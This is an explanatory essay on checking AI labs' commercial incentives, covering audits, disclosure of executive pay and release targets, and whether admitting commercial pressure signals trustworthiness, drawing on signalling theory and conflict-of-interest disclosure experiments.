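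Illinois could copy the Gujarat design by having a state agency randomly assign auditors from an approved list, collect the fees in a common fund and pay a second team to recheck some of the work. The main obstacle is that random assignment needs several capable auditing organisations, and Charnock and colleagues warn that few people have the expertise. For the same reason, they consider it impractical to ban evaluators with past ties to a lab, and put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. US financial auditors must already describe in writing each year any relationship with a client that might affect their independence.

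### Checks on the incentives themselves

Most of these checks concern models and safeguards. METR measured how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored. An Illinois auditor will compare a company's conduct with its framework. Neither has to find out whether executives earn a bonus for launching on time, or how often the company has overruled a safety team to meet a revenue target.

Executive pay is the easiest of these incentives to see. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose how they pay their top executives. These rules now apply to Anthropic but will not apply to OpenAI until it lists its shares. They exist to protect investors, so nobody has to assess whether the pay encourages hasty releases.

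Release targets are harder to check. Evaluators inside a lab might learn of goals like OpenAI's target for daily users before journalists do. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators attend meetings to see how the company decides on a release and whether it follows its written procedures. Staff might respond by moving sensitive conversations elsewhere. The paper's minimum recommendations cover monitoring, security and alignment, but not a review of commercial targets.

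Board minutes could show whether directors knew about a danger and how they weighed it against revenue. Companies have a legal reason to withhold minutes from evaluators, because a court may be able to force a company to disclose minutes it has already shared with one. OpenAI and Anthropic both face investors or opponents who might want to use such documents against them. A lawsuit can also make internal records public, but usually years after the decision.

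The Illinois audits could examine some of this evidence, because they must cover internal controls. An auditor could reasonably ask who is allowed to overrule a safety finding and whether that person's bonus depends on the release. According to Stelling and colleagues, independent risk officers and internal auditors in other dangerous industries help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. Seven of the 12 AI companies they studied scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero.

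As a useful first check, an evaluator could publish, for each major release, how many days of testing the safety team requested, how many it received and who approved the difference. This would not require board minutes or trade secrets. No current law clearly requires a lab to disclose this information, but any lab could give it to the evaluators it already hosts.

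## Whether admitting an incentive is evidence of trustworthiness

OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that making money can conflict with safety. OpenAI warned its early investors that its mission came before their returns, and Anthropic wrote in Claude's constitution that a wiser civilisation would develop AI under less commercial pressure. Such an admission is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that trustworthy companies are more likely than others to make it. Many people find these admissions reassuring because a company with something to hide seems unlikely to raise the subject.

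In this section, a trustworthy company is one that keeps its safety commitments even when doing so costs it a lot of money. Outsiders cannot observe this directly, so they must infer it from what the company says and does.

### How much an admission adds

Suppose that 100 of 200 AI companies are trustworthy, and that 90 of the trustworthy companies and 75 of the others would admit to commercial pressure. Of the 165 companies that admit it, 90 are trustworthy. An admission therefore raises the probability that a company is trustworthy only slightly, from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

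| What the company does | Trustworthy companies that do it | Other companies that do it | Chance that a company doing it is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the pressure | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 55% |
| Says nothing about it | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 29% |
| Gives up a large sum for safety | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 80% |
| Never gives up a large sum | 40 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 32% |

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely trustworthy companies are than the others to act in a given way. Trustworthy companies are 1.2 times as likely as the others to make the admission, but four times as likely to make the sacrifice. A sceptic who initially saw a 20 percent chance that a company was trustworthy should raise that estimate to 23 percent after the admission, or to 50 percent after the sacrifice.

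Repeating an admission adds almost no evidence of trustworthiness, because a company that has admitted the pressure once can easily do so again in every speech, whatever its character. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the first admission, would raise someone's confidence that the company is trustworthy from 50 to 86 percent, but repeated admissions are not independent.

A company's admission that it faces commercial pressure is much better evidence that the pressure exists than that the company can be trusted to resist it. If a doctor tells a patient that a drug company pays her, the patient has good reason to believe her, but he still doesn't know whether the payment affects what she prescribes.

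### Why words alone carry little information

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models cheap talk, which carries no direct penalty for the sender. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. The closer their interests are, the more the receiver can learn from the message.

For example, suppose an AI model's safety is a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and only the lab knows the score. A regulator wants to give the lab an amount of freedom equal to the score, while the lab always wants 10 points more. If the regulator believed the exact scores the lab reported, the lab would add 10 to each one, so the regulator can't trust exact scores.

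The lab can still credibly report whether the score is above or below 30. The regulator responds to "below 30" with 15 points of freedom and to "above 30" with 65, the middle of each range. A lab with a score of exactly 30 wants 40 points, which is 25 away from both responses, so it has no preference between the messages. Labs with lower scores do better by reporting "below", and labs with higher scores by reporting "above". If the lab wanted only 5 extra points, it could credibly report three ranges, divided at about 13 and 47. If it wanted 25 or more, the regulator could learn nothing from any message.

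Cheap talk conveys no information when every sender wants the same response. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the example of job applicants, who would all claim whatever ability brought the highest wage. Every AI company wants people to trust it, so outsiders learn nothing from a company's bare statement that money does not affect its judgement.

An admission of commercial pressure looks different because it concedes something, but untrustworthy companies would copy it if audiences rewarded it with more trust, since it takes only a paragraph to write. The 75 in the example would then rise towards 90, and the admission would stop being evidence. The gap between those numbers can last only if making the admission harms an untrustworthy company more than a trustworthy one.

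### What makes a sacrifice informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the idea of a costly signal. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but can see how much education the applicant has. If able people find education easier, they will get more of it than less able people think worthwhile, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. This works even if the education teaches nothing useful.

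In the earlier worked example of a two-month delay, a lab that cares about all of the harm is glad to wait, while one that cares only about the tenth it would have to pay for loses $1.3 billion overall by waiting.

Now suppose a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to the second company, because it helps with hiring and regulators. The company still won't wait, so outsiders can tell the two companies apart by the delay. If the reputation is worth $2 billion, both companies wait, and outsiders can't tell them apart. A sacrifice is therefore good evidence only when it costs more than an untrustworthy company could expect to recover.

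By this standard, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is much better evidence than the passage in Claude's constitution, because the company risked losses well beyond one contract. The goodwill it gained weakens the evidence somewhat, but only if Anthropic expected the goodwill when it refused.

### Whether silence is bad news

Companies can prove some facts about themselves, such as a test result that an outsider can check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and the economist Paul Milgrom, in the same year, argued that companies will volunteer such facts if buyers assume the worst about those that stay silent.

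Suppose companies' safety results range from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each result equally common. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 gain by publishing. The average among the rest is then 2, so companies with a 3 gain by publishing too, which lowers the average to 1.5. Companies with a 2 then publish as well, and only those with a 1 have no reason to publish.

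In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this argument with 324 people, who played 45 rounds in changing pairs. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The player who saw the number earned more when the guess was higher, while the guesser earned more when it was closer to the truth.

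Players showed a 4 or a 5 more than 90 percent of the time, a 2 about 45 percent of the time and a 1 only 11 percent of the time. According to the theory, guessers should have taken silence to mean a 1. Their guesses averaged about 2.2 to 2.3, or 1.9 if they learned the true number after every round. Guessing above 1 was partly justified, because some players also hid middling numbers, but the guesses were still too high. In a version with ten numbers and 84 people, guesses averaged 3.4 when the hidden numbers averaged 2.6.

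People make the same mistake outside the laboratory. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) describes research on films that studios release without showing them to critics first. Studios do this when they expect bad reviews, yet these films initially do better than films that critics have seen and mostly disliked. Users of AI models also rarely get feedback, because when a lab releases a model without a safety report, few of them ever learn what the report would have contained.

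Companies can also stay silent for innocent reasons. Jin and colleagues cite work on drug companies that keep quiet about possible health risks because they fear lawsuits, and lawyers at an AI company may also advise silence, whether or not the company is trustworthy. Suppose that, because of such advice, only 60 of the 100 trustworthy companies and 50 of the others admit to commercial pressure. An admission still raises the chance of trustworthiness to 55 percent, but silence lowers it to 44 percent instead of 29.

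The theory also covers only what a company can prove. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can show that she plays at least at a certain level but cannot prove that she plays no better. A lab could prove that a bonus depends on a launch date by publishing the contract, but it has no comparable way to prove how little the bonus influenced the executive who approved the launch.

### Advisers who disclosed a conflict

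*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes the best-known psychology experiment on what people do after they disclose a conflict of interest. It found that disclosure can make their advice worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details.

The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some of them, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely and gave the estimators written suggestions. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Two other groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these, a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed this incentive to the estimator.

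The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Advisers' interest | Average advice | Advice above the adviser's own private estimate | Estimators' average error | Estimators' pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Advisers who knew that their conflict of interest would be disclosed to the estimator exaggerated more than twice as much as those whose conflict stayed hidden. Estimators trusted them less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The average gap between advice and estimate grew by about $2.50, while the advice rose by $4. The estimators made larger errors as a result and appeared to earn less, though the difference in pay was only borderline statistically significant.

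Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. They may have exaggerated because they expected the estimator to discount their advice. Or they may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect Cain calls moral licensing.

People tended to undervalue the jars, which weakened the experiment because inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain and his co-authors therefore ran another with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser worked with the same estimator throughout and wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. Estimators discounted the advice significantly, unlike before, but Cain reports that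 disclosure again had similar effects on what people earned.

Warnings also do little to reduce the influence of a suggested number. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some were told that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Their answers still followed the suggested figure, and the warnings made no significant difference. A reader who sees a lab's estimate of its own risk could likewise stay close to that estimate even after the lab admits that it gains from a low one.

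### Advisers who could refuse the conflict

The advisers in these experiments could not avoid their conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can avoid one.

Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and were told how many were filled. Advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they guessed the total to within 10. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser earned $5 if the advisee guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Disclosure backfired again, with advisers overstating the number by 92 on average when they had to disclose their pay, compared with 29 when they did not.

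In the second experiment, advisers could avoid the conflict of interest by choosing to be paid for accuracy. 63 percent accepted the conflict when nobody would learn of their choice, but only 33 percent did when they had to disclose it. Advice improved because fewer advisers had a reason to mislead, and the share of advisees who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 percent.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave a similar result. When there was no disclosure, 39 percent accepted the conflict, compared with 16 percent when disclosure was compulsory. In a further group, where advisers could decide whether to disclose and advisees would learn if an adviser chose not to, about 24 percent accepted it.

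This last group comes closest to the question about companies, because its members chose whether to admit an interest. All 65 advisers who had refused the conflict revealed that fact. Of the 20 who had accepted it, the 11 who admitted it overstated the number by 118 on average, and the 9 who hid it overstated it by 159. The admission may have been a slight sign of honesty, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. Both groups gave very misleading advice, while the advisers without a conflict were almost exactly right. Advisees would have learned far more from whether an adviser had a conflict than from whether the adviser admitted it.

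### How far the results apply to companies

A lab that sells access to its models cannot avoid having a commercial incentive, so in this respect it resembles the advisers who had no choice. But it can avoid many particular conflicts, for example by not tying an executive's bonus to a launch date or by letting someone without shares approve releases. The dot experiments suggest that compulsory disclosure would be most useful for avoidable conflicts like these, because some companies would drop them rather than announce them.

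There is evidence that businesses change their behaviour when they have to disclose information. Sah and Loewenstein point to Los Angeles, where restaurants improved their hygiene after they had to display standard rating cards. Loewenstein and colleagues find that in many studies disclosure does little to change the audience's behaviour but often changes the discloser's, and that the change can be for the worse.

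Disclosure could work better for companies than for the advisers. The advisers were anonymous and played for a few dollars, while an AI company deals with the same customers and regulators for years, and journalists and competitors look for its mistakes. Moral licensing may also be weaker, because the person who writes a company's admission is rarely the one who decides when to release a model. However, in the house-price experiment, the same people stayed together and learned the true prices in the later rounds, and disclosure still made the advice worse.

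Other differences from the experiment make disclosure less useful in an AI company's safety report. An estimator who saw the note had only one number to correct and knew that the adviser gained from a high guess, whereas someone reading a safety report does not know which of its many judgements the incentive affected. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) makes a related criticism of the experiments in which disclosure helped, arguing that it works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Staff who give their company the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous test are probably not lying, which makes their bias harder to notice.

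The effect of admitting an incentive may also depend on a company's culture. In several studies with money at stake, Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could increase or decrease bias. It reminded advisers of what they thought people in their position normally did, so it reduced bias when they thought the norm was to put clients first and increased it when they thought the norm was self-interest. If the same is true of labs, admitting commercial pressure could make staff more careful at one company and less careful at another.

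The researchers decided at random who had to disclose, so the experiments mostly measure how disclosure changes behaviour. The experiments provide much less evidence about what kind of adviser chooses to disclose. Answering that question for companies requires comparing what they admit with what they later do.

### The case for candour

If a company has written that commercial pressure can distort its judgement, employees can quote the passage when a manager wants to shorten a test. Legislators can cite it when they consider whether labs should grade their own models, and the company will find it hard to deny the conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities is useful in this way, whatever his reasons for writing it.

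Admissions also make later denial harder, which may cost an untrustworthy company more than a trustworthy one. Suppose a written admission would add $500 million to the damages a company pays if a court finds that it put revenue before safety. A careful company that sees a 2 percent chance of such a finding expects the admission to cost it $10 million, while a careless company that sees a 30 percent chance expects a cost of $150 million. A difference like this could deter some careless companies from copying the admission, and so preserve its value as evidence.

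The more specific an admission is, the stronger this effect. Almost any company can say that competition is intense, because everyone already knows it, but few would volunteer that they had cut a safety test from six weeks to four to meet a launch date. If 30 percent of trustworthy companies and 10 percent of the others would admit something like that, the admission would raise the chance that a company is trustworthy from 50 to 75 percent, nearly as much as the large sacrifice in the first example.

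Anthropic's statement in its prospectus that people have got past its safeguards is more reliable than a similar statement in a speech, because investors could sue if it were false. But an untrustworthy company would have had much the same legal reason to include it, so disclosures made under legal pressure are weaker evidence of a company's character than voluntary ones.

Another reason not to dismiss candour is that companies will learn to keep quiet if the public treats every admission as proof of guilt, and outsiders will then lose information they could have used. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) studied advisers who gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict, and they call the damage to the relationship a "disclosure penalty".

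### The case against it

Admitting an incentive can become an excuse for acting on it. A company that says competition forces it to move quickly is describing a real pressure, but it is also shifting some of the blame to its competitors. Its staff may come to blame the industry each time they shorten a test, and the public may find it harder to complain because it was warned. Moral licensing suggests this danger, although nobody has shown it happening inside a frontier lab.

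Admitting an incentive can also be good marketing. Many of the researchers that labs most want to hire are worried about AI, and so are some of the officials who might regulate it. Both groups are likely to prefer a company that seems to share their concerns. Cain cites research showing that managers who disclose bad news about future earnings seem more credible, at least for a short time. If the benefits are large enough, untrustworthy companies could become more eager than trustworthy ones to admit an incentive, while some trustworthy companies stay quiet on their lawyers' advice. If 90 percent of untrustworthy companies and 75 percent of trustworthy ones made the admission, a company that made it would have a 45 percent chance of being trustworthy, down from 50 percent.

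Disclosure may also take the place of change. The journalist James Surowiecki, whom Cain quotes, complained in 2002 that full disclosure had become popular on Wall Street because it "requires no substantive change". A lab can write and publish a thoughtful passage on commercial pressure in an afternoon, whereas letting someone with no financial stake decide whether to release a model would take months to arrange and reduce the lab's control. If the passage satisfies critics, the lab has less reason to make the harder change.

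These objections show that an admission is weak evidence of good character, because a company may have selfish reasons to make it. They give much less reason to think the admission is useless, because a regulator can quote it against the company even if it was written as marketing.

The value of admitting an incentive depends on somebody using the admission. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), a review of research on disclosure, argues for involving third parties and for looking beyond transparency to how disclosure changes advisers' behaviour. For a lab, an outside evaluator could take an admitted pressure, such as a launch target, and check which decisions it affected.

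### Trust and trustworthiness

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill separated trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is the quality that makes someone deserve it. She has long argued that we should trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who are not. People who worry about a decline in trust often ask for more of it, but more trust is not good in itself, since people can trust a fraud.

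O'Neill doubts that transparency can achieve this. She argues that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that publishing more information does not necessarily reduce deception. People also need to be able to understand the information and check it. A lab could publish hundreds of pages about its incentives and still leave the public no better able to judge whether it keeps its promises.

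She also points out that it is sensible to trust someone in some matters and not in others. In a 2013 talk, her example was a schoolteacher she would trust to teach a class but not to drive the school minibus. An AI lab might similarly be reliable about reporting test results and unreliable about delaying a profitable model, so a single probability of trustworthiness, like the one in the earlier example, is too crude. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is good evidence that it will defend a clear limit on how customers use its models, but weaker evidence that it would stop training a model.

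O'Neill thinks people can show they are trustworthy by making themselves vulnerable to those who rely on them. Her example is a shop that lets customers return goods without giving a reason. Grossman's work on warranties explains why this is convincing. If a shop refunds $100 for every faulty item, the promise costs $2 a sale when 2 percent of its goods are faulty and $20 a sale when 20 percent are, so a shop with bad goods has much more reason not to make it.

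A lab could agree to pay $1 billion if an independent inspector finds that it skipped a safety test it had promised. A company that expected to carry out its tests might put the chance of paying at 1 percent, for an expected cost of $10 million. One that expected to skip them whenever a competitor got ahead might put it at 50 percent, for an expected cost of $500 million. Agreeing would give outsiders better evidence than another admission that the pressure exists, because a company that expected to skip tests would have a strong reason to refuse. The inspector would need to be someone the lab could not dismiss, and the promise would need to be precise enough for the inspector to tell whether the lab had kept it.
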